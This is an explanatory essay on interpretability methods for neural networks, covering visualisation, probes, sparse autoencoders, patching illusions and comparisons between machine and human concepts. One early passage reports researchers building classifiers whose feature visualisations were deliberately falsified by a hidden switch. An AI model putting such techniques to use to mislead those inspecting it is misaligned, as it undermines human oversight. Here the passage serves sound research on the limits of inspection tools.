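Feature visualisation avoids having to choose a collection of images. It starts from random noise and adjusts the image until it activates a unit as strongly as possible, as researchers did with the curve detectors. In the invented case, making the image green would raise the activation by 6, and making it look like grass would add 1 more. The result would show green grass, and nobody could tell from looking at it that nearly all of the increase came from the colour.

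Adding the image with the lowest activation, a brown wall, wouldn't help distinguish the greenness direction from a real grass detector. A real grass detector might have activations of 8 for green grass, 7 for brown grass, 2 for a green wall and 1 for a brown wall. The greenness direction has the same highest and lowest images, with the same activations. The two differ only on brown grass and the green wall.

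Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Don't trust your eyes*. Knowing a function's highest and lowest points doesn't guarantee that you can predict whether its value for a new input will be nearer the top or the bottom. This holds for neural networks and even for much simpler functions. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that visualisations usually mislead.

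The same researchers also built networks with deliberately false visualisations. They trained a small classifier to tell photographs from the artificial images that appear during optimisation, which it did with 99.49 per cent accuracy, and used its output as a switch. Given a photograph, a unit for feathers would respond as before, but given an artificial image, it would pass on the response of another unit, such as one for donuts. Anyone who visualised the feather unit would see a donut. When the researchers gave every output unit of InceptionV1 such a switch, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They used a different method to make all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

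The test on an ordinary InceptionV1 matters more, because few people will encounter a sabotaged network. Geirhos and colleagues checked whether the visualisation of a class activates the same units as photographs of that class. They used a scale on which 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The visualisations scored roughly 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

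The researchers accept that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in its low-level features. But agreement in the early layers is the most useful kind for somebody trying to identify a low-level statistic. The test covered only visualisations of output units, so visualisations of early units, such as edge detectors, may be more faithful.

### Probes and dead salmon

A researcher using a probe chooses the label first, such as "grass", then collects photographs with and without grass and trains a simple classifier to separate their internal vectors. Suppose 90 per cent of the grass photographs are green and 90 per cent of the others, all of walls, are brown. If individual photographs stay close to the means, a probe that outputs "grass" whenever the value along the greenness direction exceeds 4.5 will be right about 90 per cent of the time. On equal numbers of green grass, brown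 grass, green walls and brown walls, it will be right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

Probes can also succeed on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. In a similar test on AI, a simple probe used the internal vectors of a BERT with random weights to predict, better than chance, whether sentences from film reviews were positive.

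Statistical corrections deal with chance findings, but a network with random weights can still carry real information about its input. A random mixture of red, green and blue values differs between a lawn and a brown wall, so an untrained image network probably has many directions with a colour effect. If the invented direction's colour effect were no larger than the effects in an untrained network, the researchers couldn't claim that training had produced it. The label "greenness" would still fit, because a random baseline tests whether the network learned to compute something, not what the vector tracks.

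The paper on dead salmon therefore recommends comparisons with several kinds of network, including ones with random weights throughout, ones with only one block of layers randomised, and partly trained copies. These comparisons help show where the information comes from. For instance, if a probe on a language model works equally well when everything after the embeddings is random, the embeddings already contained the information the probe uses.

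### Automatic descriptions

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of directions, too many for people to label. Researchers usually automate the work:

1. They show a language model some excerpts in which a direction is active, and ask for a description.
2. They give a language model the description and new excerpts, some with the right words marked and some with the wrong ones, and ask which are right.
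3. They score the description by how well these answers separate the two kinds, often as an AUC.

An image version of this procedure would mislabel the invented direction. The describer would see lawns and write "grass". That description would score well because the test photographs would come from the same collection, where most green things are grass.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested automated interpretability scores on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on copies with random weights. As a control, they used a model that received fresh noise in place of each token. For each autoencoder, they scored the descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random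 versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models.

The descriptions of the random networks' features may well have been accurate. Many of these features were active on only one token or a few, which made their activity easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and found that the spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the random ones. A late-layer feature that responds only to the word "lawn" might therefore score well under the label "gardening", although it carries no information beyond the identity of one token.

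In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. On the trained language model Gemma-2-2B, they compared normal autoencoders with three restricted kinds. One kept its dictionary of directions fixed at random values. Another kept fixed the random patterns that determine when each feature is active. The third could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for their feature descriptions, against 0.90 for normal training. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at predicting a concept from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used features to edit the model's answers.

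The third kind of autoencoder is less random than it sounds, because it still had room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that point, and in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's vectors, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the start. The comparison still counts against the scores, because they barely distinguish a freely trained dictionary from a heavily restricted one.

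### Recoloured photographs and fresh predictions

Photographs of brown lawns also tend to show drier weather and stronger sunlight than photographs of green ones. The researchers in this invented example can rule out these differences by changing only the colour in a photograph. If turning a lawn brown lowers its activation from 8 to about 2, and turning a brown wall green raises it from 1 to about 7, the direction isn't tracking the weather or grass of every colour. If the recoloured lawn stays near 8, the direction isn't tracking greenness, but it might be responding to grass or to the texture or setting that usually comes with it.

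The editing software could also leave a trace that changes the activation, as image processing did in the encoders described earlier. The researchers should therefore run some photographs through the same software with a colour change too small to matter. If the activation drops for these photographs, the editing itself has an effect.

Recolouring doesn't show which aspect of greenness the direction tracks, but testing a wall that is half green and half brown would help. The activation should be about 4, halfway between 1 and 7, if the direction tracks average greenness, and nearer 7 if it tracks the presence of any large green surface. Shuffling the pixels would help distinguish average greenness from a green texture.

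The researchers next use the label to predict activations for new kinds of photograph, preferably from another source, and write the predictions down before measuring anything. For "greenness", they would predict high activations for green cars and snooker tables and low ones for hay. If the predictions hold, the label applies beyond the photographs of lawns and walls that suggested it. If green cars score low, the direction may respond to green only when it appears with something else, such as vegetation or a rough surface.

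When two properties always vary together, as tanks and darkness do if tanks appear only in dark photographs, good predictions can't show which one the vector represents. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of texts whose sentiment and topic always change at the same time.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues sort evidence by a ladder from the theory of causation. On the lowest rung, a description that predicts when a feature is active establishes an association. On the second, changing the feature and watching the output supports a claim about the average effect of that change on the inputs tested. The top rung concerns what would have happened for one input under a change that nobody made, and claims there require further assumptions. The group thinks that many claims about features belong on the top rung, while the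 evidence for them comes from the lower two.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Recolouring changes the input, so it tests what affects the direction. To test how the direction affects later layers, researchers can use patching, which replaces an activation with one from another input. The invented researchers run the network on a brown wall, replace its activation of 1 with the 7 from a green wall, and see whether the score for "lawn" rises. If it does, later layers can use this activation when recognising lawns. "Grass" could still be the wrong label, because the direction may represent greenness, which later layers may use as evidence of grass. If the score doesn't change, later layers may ignore the activation, or another part of the network may compensate.

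Patching a direction can also create an effect that doesn't occur when the network runs normally. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. Given a number x, the units hold (x, 0, x). The network outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so the output is always x. The first unit doesn't affect the output. The second could, but it is dormant because it is always 0.

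Suppose the network runs on an input of 1 and the patch comes from a run on 5. Copying the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second patch turns a difference in the useless first unit into activity in the dormant second one. A researcher who looked only at the output might conclude that the network normally sends x through those two units.

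Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In their sentences, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to a person whom the model has to name. The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. The researchers trained directions to carry information about which name came first, and patched them from sentences with the names in the opposite order. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. At 100 per cent, the preference is gone. One direction was inside an MLP in layer 8, and the other was in the residual stream, the main vector that each layer passes to the next:

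| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP vector slightly strengthened the right answer, which agrees with earlier work that found no significant role for this MLP. Yet patching one direction within the vector had a large effect. The vector has 3,072 dimensions and the MLP's output has 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't influence anything later in the model. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in these disconnected dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. Removing the disconnected part of a direction in the residual stream made little difference, and further experiments supported the view that the model uses that direction.

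In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". In their view, such effects are facts about how networks represent information, and interpretability methods should find them. They also think the MLP result is too weak to matter, because the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. But a patch can halve the model's preference for the right name without changing any answers, for example by lowering its probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the objection, arguing that circuits often spread a signal over several components and that three components with effects of this size would change the answer.

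In their reply, Wu and colleagues also calculate that the removal test would reject even the third unit of the small network, which carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of that unit's direction reduces the output from 5 to 1.8. This calculation, however, uses a direction shorter than 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling the direction to that length restores the output to 5, but it does the same for the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the three units would exchange the directions' roles. In GPT-2, they say, a similar redescription would have to mix the MLP with other parts of the model.

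The comparison with the whole vector is useful whichever side is right. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the vector has the opposite effect. If the approximation holds in GPT-2's MLP, everything outside the trained direction must have had an effect of about −55 per cent.

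Methods that reward a larger effect tend to select directions that leave this opposition out. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, judged film reviews, and a trained direction in its final vector moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole vector did. When they trained directions in fourteen models to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of exceeding it, most of the excess disappeared. If the invented researchers had found their direction by maximising the score for "lawn", a large patching effect would partly reflect how they had searched.

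### What a dictionary leaves out

Even a well-tested label covers only one direction, and a dictionary of such directions doesn't reproduce the whole vector. The normal autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma accounted for 85 per cent of the variance. The missing part can affect the output. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, sparse features replaced the output of every MLP in an 18-layer language model, and the modified model's top prediction matched the original's for only about half the prompts. Researchers can make such a replacement exact for a single prompt, but only by adding back the errors and freezing other calculations at their original values.

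Sparse autoencoders may be especially likely to miss low-level statistics or split them across several features. They describe each input with a few active features, which suits things that are absent from most images, such as donuts. Every photograph has an average brightness, so a brightness feature would have to be active nearly all the time, and training discourages that. The autoencoder might spread brightness over many features or leave it in its reconstruction error. A network may therefore track brightness even if the autoencoder has no feature for it.

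A feature can also fail to activate on inputs that fit its label. In *feature absorption*, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which fails on the word "short" because a separate feature for that word already includes the information. A greenness feature could similarly fail to activate on lawns because a lawn feature had absorbed that part of it. Its strongest examples would then be walls and cars, and its label would be wrong about lawns, the most common green thing in the photographs.

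To measure how much an autoencoder can miss, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial vectors by mixing 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at once, and some were much rarer than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43 per cent. When every direction was equally common, that same autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent and the others almost none. The true directions in a real network are unknown, so researchers can't tell which of these cases applies.

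The dictionary also depends on the random starting point of training. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points often share less than half their features. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary. One dictionary might have "greenness" where another has "green and smooth" and "green and rough", and both may describe the same vectors equally well.

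Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat this as a problem of *identifiability*, meaning whether the data allow only one answer. Their simplest example fits the grass case. Suppose a reading is high for half of all photographs and low for the other half. One explanation is that three-quarters of the photographs contain grass, that grass gives a high reading two-thirds of the time, and that everything else gives a low one. Another is that half the photographs are green, and that green always gives a high reading and other colours a low one. Both explanations predict the same readings, but they have different implications for individual photographs. A photograph with a low reading has an even chance of containing grass under the first explanation, and is certainly not green under the second.

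More readings of the same kind can't settle which explanation is correct. Squires and Ravikumar set out conditions under which only one explanation remains, apart from trivial changes such as renaming the concepts. Those conditions are assumptions about how concepts occur and combine, and somebody has to justify them for each network. For grass and greenness, recoloured photographs are an easier test, because the two explanations predict different results for them.

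### No feature, or a feature without a name

Some directions fit no label. They may not represent separate concepts at all, so the lack of a label doesn't show that they represent non-human concepts.

Work on sparse autoencoders often assumes both that a network stores each quantity it uses as a direction and that each direction has a meaning people can state without reference to the rest of the network. Either assumption could hold without the other. A network that repeats a procedure might count the repetitions along one direction, and this count wouldn't correspond to anything in the input. Conversely, the months have an ordinary meaning, but Llama represents them on a circle, which needs at least two directions.

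A network may also do something without representing it separately anywhere. A chess program that chooses a move by searching through thousands of continuations has no single number that explains the choice, because the choice depends on the whole search. If a network recognised lawns through many small, overlapping rules, a dictionary would still divide its vectors into directions, but some of those directions would be arbitrary.

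A real feature that nobody can name should reappear when researchers train new dictionaries. It should also be harder to replace with a neighbouring direction than an arbitrary slice of the network's activation space, and changing it should have more consistent effects across contexts. These signs aren't conclusive, since features can also recur just because they are frequent. Researchers disagree about whether any experiment could tell the two cases apart, partly because they haven't agreed on a way to define "feature" that doesn't depend on what people can interpret.

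Researchers may also fail to label a direction because they used the wrong tests. Multiplication looked like noise until Nguyen put the numbers in a different order. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compare this kind of situation to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet because one is magnetised. A direction that nobody can label from its top examples might make sense once researchers vary the right property of the input.

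### The order of the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that need only new inputs. They take little compute, and a patching result is hard to interpret without knowing what the direction tracks.

1. Name a simpler rival and find inputs on which the two labels disagree. For "grass" and "greenness", these are green walls and brown lawns. If no such inputs exist, the evidence can't favour either label.
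2. Predict the activations on new inputs from a different source. A failure means that the label describes the collection that suggested it, or only part of what the direction responds to.
3. Repeat the analysis on random directions and on a network with random weights. If the scores are just as good, they don't show that the network learned the property or that this direction is special. The label may still be a correct description of something in the input.
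4. Edit one property at a time, with a control for the editing. If the activation doesn't follow the property in the label, the direction tracks something that usually accompanies it, and the search for a label starts again.
5. Remove the direction, then patch it, and compare the result with a patch of the whole vector. If removal has no effect, the network may not use the information, or it may have a backup. If patching changes unrelated answers too, the label is too narrow. If the direction has a larger effect than the whole vector, the researchers should check for a disconnected part and ask whether their method rewarded large effects.
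6. Train the dictionary again from other starting points, and measure what it leaves out. If the direction doesn't return, it is one convenient description among several, and a label may fit the space spanned by a group of related directions better than any one of them. If the part left out affects the output, the list of labels is incomplete, however well each label passed the earlier tests.

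## Comparisons with human perception and attempts to teach machine concepts

A label can fit a vector only if people have, or can form, a concept that matches what the vector tracks. Some researchers expect such matches to be common because certain concepts are useful to anything that learns about the world. Others expect capable networks to rely on concepts that people don't have. Some evidence comes from comparing networks with people and from trying to teach people what a network has learned.

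### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis* in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*. It makes three claims:

1. The world abstracts well. A short summary of a system contains nearly everything about it that matters to things far away.
2. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
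3. Many kinds of learner, including neural networks, settle on roughly the same summaries.

When balls bounce around in a box, their number, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, but chaos soon makes their exact positions and speeds unpredictable. Gases behave in much the same way, so predicting how a gas will affect its surroundings takes little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. On this hypothesis, any good learner that dealt with gases would arrive at something like temperature.

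In a follow-up, Wentworth simulated a large set of variables with random links between them. Two distant regions had 110 variables each, but 3 to 10 dimensions were enough to describe how they varied together. This supports the first claim but doesn't test the second, because people have no everyday concepts for parts of a random network.

Temperature reflects the average energy of molecules, so it is itself a low-order statistic. The hypothesis therefore allows for networks that compute averages, but it predicts that people will also find those averages useful.

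*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another researcher's interpretation of what Olah thinks, describes the contrary expectation. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones use confused concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones. Concepts then become clearer until models reach about human level. Beyond that level, the concepts stay crisp but become "quite alien".

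*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) argues that AI is unlikely to drift from human concepts of things people perceive, such as dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. It considers drift likely in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts, and in specialised domains such as games.

If Wentworth is right, networks should share concepts with each other and with people, and people should be able to learn any unfamiliar ones, as somebody from the tropics can learn what snow is. If Olah is right, that becomes less true once networks pass human level. Below that level, both views predict that better networks will be easier to understand, so studying most image classifiers can't do much to show which view is right.

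The hypothesis is also hard to refute. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first developed a concept of blue, few people would count that against the hypothesis. Image classifiers and people also receive different input, since classifiers learn from still photographs while people move around and touch things. A defender could therefore attribute almost any mismatch between their concepts to that difference. A reply to Wentworth's post distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which one set of concepts is best, from a weaker one, in which several sets are useful. The weaker version is more plausible, but it gives less reason to expect a network's concepts to match ours.

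### Images that a network can't tell apart

Two stimuli are *metamers* if they differ physically but look the same to an observer. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They adjusted random noise until it gave a chosen layer nearly the same internal vector as a natural photograph. Every later layer then matched too, and the network gave the same answer for both images.

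The four-pixel photograph has the rows (0.9, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.1) and the vector (0.5, 0.6). An image with the rows (0.7, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.3) has the same vector, so it is a metamer of the photograph, and it still shows bright sky above dark ground. If a later layer kept only the mean brightness, turning the photograph upside down would also produce a metamer, although a person would see the difference at once. Metamers therefore show what a layer has discarded. If the last layers of a network kept only pixel statistics, its metamers could look like static that matches the original image's statistics.

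Feather and colleagues tested ten image classifiers by having people sort the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. For most networks, metamers from early layers were fully recognisable and closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to guessing by the last ones. Many metamers from the last layers looked like noise, and people's mistakes had no consistent pattern, but the networks classified these images as easily as they classified the photographs.

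The results were similar for two networks that recognise spoken words and for four image networks trained without labels. Training on repainted photographs makes networks rely more on shape than texture, but it didn't make the metamers more recognisable, so texture bias doesn't explain the mismatch.

People recognised the metamers of all five adversarially trained image networks more often than those of standard ones, while training with random changes of the same size didn't help. Even so, metamers from late layers remained harder to recognise than photographs. Robustness to attack doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because in a set of 25 adversarially trained networks it had no significant correlation with how recognisable the metamers were. Two modified versions of AlexNet were also equally robust, yet the one modified to reduce *aliasing* had much more recognisable metamers. Aliasing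 occurs when a layer that skips positions makes fine patterns indistinguishable from coarse ones.

Feather and colleagues then tested each network on the other networks' metamers. Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet50, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. The metamers that other networks recognised tended to be the ones that people recognised, so much of the mismatch with people comes from quirks of individual networks.

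This counts against a strong form of Wentworth's third claim, since networks trained for the same task learned to ignore different things. It also counts against the idea that networks all process their inputs in the same non-human way, because they should then have recognised each other's metamers. The transfer of non-robust features shows that different networks do use some of the same patterns that people miss, but these weren't enough to make one network's metamers recognisable to another.

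The test has limits. Metamers made from late layers look nothing like photographs, so two networks could compute nearly the same thing for every photograph and still respond differently to the metamers. Failing the test doesn't mean a representation is foreign to people. Feather and colleagues note that human hearing seems to use statistics averaged over time, although people can't recognise speech in sounds that match only those statistics. Passing also proves little, since a network that copied its input unchanged would pass.

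People might have quirks of their own. Nobody can measure a brain in enough detail to generate its metamers by this method, although *MAME* describes a search guided by human feedback. Feather and colleagues doubt that such quirks are unavoidable, because changes to training and design reduced them in networks. Their doubt is reasonable, but no change they tried removed the quirks completely.

### The same choice for different reasons

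Suppose a person and a network are asked to pick the odd one out from a leaf, a cucumber and a brick. Both might choose the brick, the person because the other two come from plants and the network because the other two are green. In that case, given a leaf, a green jumper and a brown log, the person would choose the jumper and the network would choose the log.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used this kind of task to compare people with the image classifier VGG-16. They had 4.7 million human choices about photographs of 1,854 objects. To get choices from the network, they took its vectors for three photographs from the layer just before the output, multiplied each pair of vectors entry by entry and added up the products. They treated the pair with the highest total as the most similar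 and the third photograph as the odd one out.

They then looked for a short list of properties, or dimensions, that could predict each set of choices. Each object scored zero or more on every dimension, and most scores were zero. This gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from which source, judged whether each was semantic (such as "food-related"), visual (such as "green" or "round"), mixed or unclear. Semantic dimensions dominated for people, while visual and mixed ones were much more common for VGG-16. Four other networks also leaned towards visual dimensions, though CLIP did so less strongly.

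Few of these dimensions seem alien. The experts found the network's dimensions harder to interpret overall, but rated only 8.6 per cent of them unclear, compared with 7.4 per cent of the human ones. "Green" and "round" are low-level properties with ordinary names. But the method favours dimensions that people can interpret, because it looks for a small number of properties that each apply to only some objects.

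Human and network dimensions with similar labels also differed. The correlation between human and network similarities was 0.55 overall, and the best-matched pair of dimensions reached 0.80. But some animals scored very low on a network dimension that seemed to represent animals, while cages and mesh scored high. The researchers had tested the network's labels by generating images to maximise particular dimensions and by editing colours, shapes and backgrounds, and the results had mostly agreed with the labels. They noticed the discrepancies only when they compared the network's dimensions directly with human ones.

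In a sizeable share of cases, the network and people made the same choice based on different dimensions. As with the clock and pizza procedures for addition, agreement on answers therefore doesn't show that two systems compute the same thing. Neither does agreement with brain recordings. Four of the first five networks that Feather and colleagues tested were among the top 11 in a ranking of how well networks predict brain responses, but people couldn't recognise metamers generated from these networks' late layers.

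Agreement is still useful evidence about what a system tracks, especially on inputs where rival explanations predict different answers, such as the jumper and the log. It is much weaker evidence about how the system computes its answer. Two networks can also agree because they learned from similar data, as with the waves in language models' number embeddings.

VGG-16's dimensions are more visual than people's, but that alone doesn't show that it sees differently. People judging similarity can draw on everything they know about an object, including what it is for. Mahner and colleagues point out that human vision might also rely on visual properties to recognise objects, before that wider knowledge comes in.

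### Do larger networks become easier to understand?

A larger network has more units, so it might need less superposition, and each unit might have a clearer meaning. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine image networks. The smallest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), has 6.8 million weights, and the largest has 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

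The researchers chose units at random, which addresses the objection that interpretability researchers pick units that are easy to interpret. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new images would activate it more. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses about 767 units.

When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Images optimised to activate a unit helped them less. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were somewhat harder to interpret. Networks that classified more accurately weren't easier to interpret, nor were those whose decisions were more like people's.

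The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how well people understood the units. The new images in the main test were among those that activated a unit most and least, and accuracy fell sharply with less extreme ones. A person can also succeed with the wrong label, such as "grass" for the invented greenness direction. However, a large network could have clear directions spread over many units, and this test would miss them.

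In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found a similar lack of improvement when they measured how well image networks matched human similarity judgements. A network's size and architecture had essentially no effect on the match, while its training data and training task mattered much more. Networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects.

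The scores barely changed, which is evidence against the idea that concepts become steadily more human as networks improve. The results don't show a clear drift towards alien concepts either. All these networks date from 2023 or earlier and are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a better place to look for concepts beyond the human level, because programs have long played better than any person. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, though a probe can't show that the network uses those concepts.

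Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have:

1. They found positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Concepts that matter there probably formed late in training.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They searched for a direction, with as few non-zero entries as possible, whose reading was at least as high at every step of the preferred line. They reversed this condition for plans that avoid something.
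3. They tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. This version had to choose the same move as the finished program less than 20 per cent of the time on positions that illustrated the concept. It then trained on some of those positions, and the researchers tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
4. They checked whether the main directions in AlphaZero's vectors for its own games could reconstruct the concept better than those for human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

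Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would remain. The last step tests novelty only indirectly, because a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely arises in human games, and the comparison could still classify it as new.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on these concepts. They next saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. A correct answer was one that matched AlphaZero's:

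| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which made AlphaZero's queen sacrifice worthwhile a few moves later. AlphaZero had combined familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. One grandmaster called a later part of the same concept "not natural".

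Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It used four puzzles per concept before teaching and about four after, so a couple of easier puzzles in the second set could account for much of the improvement on any one concept. The grandmasters might also have just learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers doubt that this had much effect on such experienced players, but they had no comparison group of grandmasters. They did run a comparison with AI students, which learned a concept faster from positions that illustrated it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. A similar comparison with people would help show whether the grandmasters learned the concepts themselves.

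If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, then humans can understand them, even though they were unfamiliar. But people can learn a concept from examples without being able to describe it. Schut and colleagues say that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts, and that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The grandmasters also predicted AlphaZero's moves, not how strongly a direction inside its network was active. By the standard used here, the concepts are only partly legible to humans.

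### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues could rely on the grandmasters' skill at spotting patterns, but they suggest that other fields might need new language. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should coin words for machine concepts they need to learn and for human concepts they want to teach machines. A good new word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey precise information. "Grass" might be too vague for a direction that tracks a certain green texture, while a list of pixel weights would be too detailed to use in conversation.

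*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) develops a way to teach such words to a language model. The researchers add a new token to the model's vocabulary and freeze all the existing weights. They pair requests such as "Give me a c₁ answer", where c₁ is the new word, with answers that fit the intended concept. They then adjust the new word's embedding until the model can predict those answers. The embedding starts as a copy of an unrelated word's, so the model has to learn the meaning from how the new word is used.

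The training answers for a word meaning "long" averaged 1,512 words, while the open model Gemma-3-4B normally wrote 778. Those for a word meaning "short" averaged 90 words, while the model normally wrote 787. Hewitt and colleagues had earlier used one new word to control the length of answers and another to make answers more varied.

These examples mostly show people teaching a concept to a machine, since anyone can count the words in an answer. Teaching people a machine's concept is harder, because a new word might reliably change a model's behaviour without people knowing what it means, and might do so through several internal vectors at once. To test whether people had learned such a concept, researchers could show them examples of the word in use, then ask them to predict how strongly the corresponding vector would activate on new inputs.

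### Features that people might never grasp

The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him. Researchers use his name for networks that succeed through a misleading cue, like the one in the tank story. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, worries about the opposite case, in which a network succeeds by finding a feature that really predicts the answer but that people have no concept for and may not be able to recognise.

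Boge thinks current networks have *functional concept proxies* rather than concepts in the full sense. These are parts of a network that give it some of the abilities that concepts give people, but they fail in revealing ways. A network with only a proxy for a feature probably couldn't explain that feature to anyone. Scientists could then end up with accurate predictions that nobody understands. One of his examples is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who said AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly improving our understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

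That example shows that people hadn't yet understood what the network learned, not that they couldn't. The chess study is some evidence that they sometimes can, but it doesn't show how often. Its third step kept only concepts that another network could learn from a small set of examples, so any that were very hard to teach would probably have been removed before a grandmaster saw them. A much better test of Boge's worry would be to choose concepts at random from those that affect AlphaZero's play and try to teach all of them.
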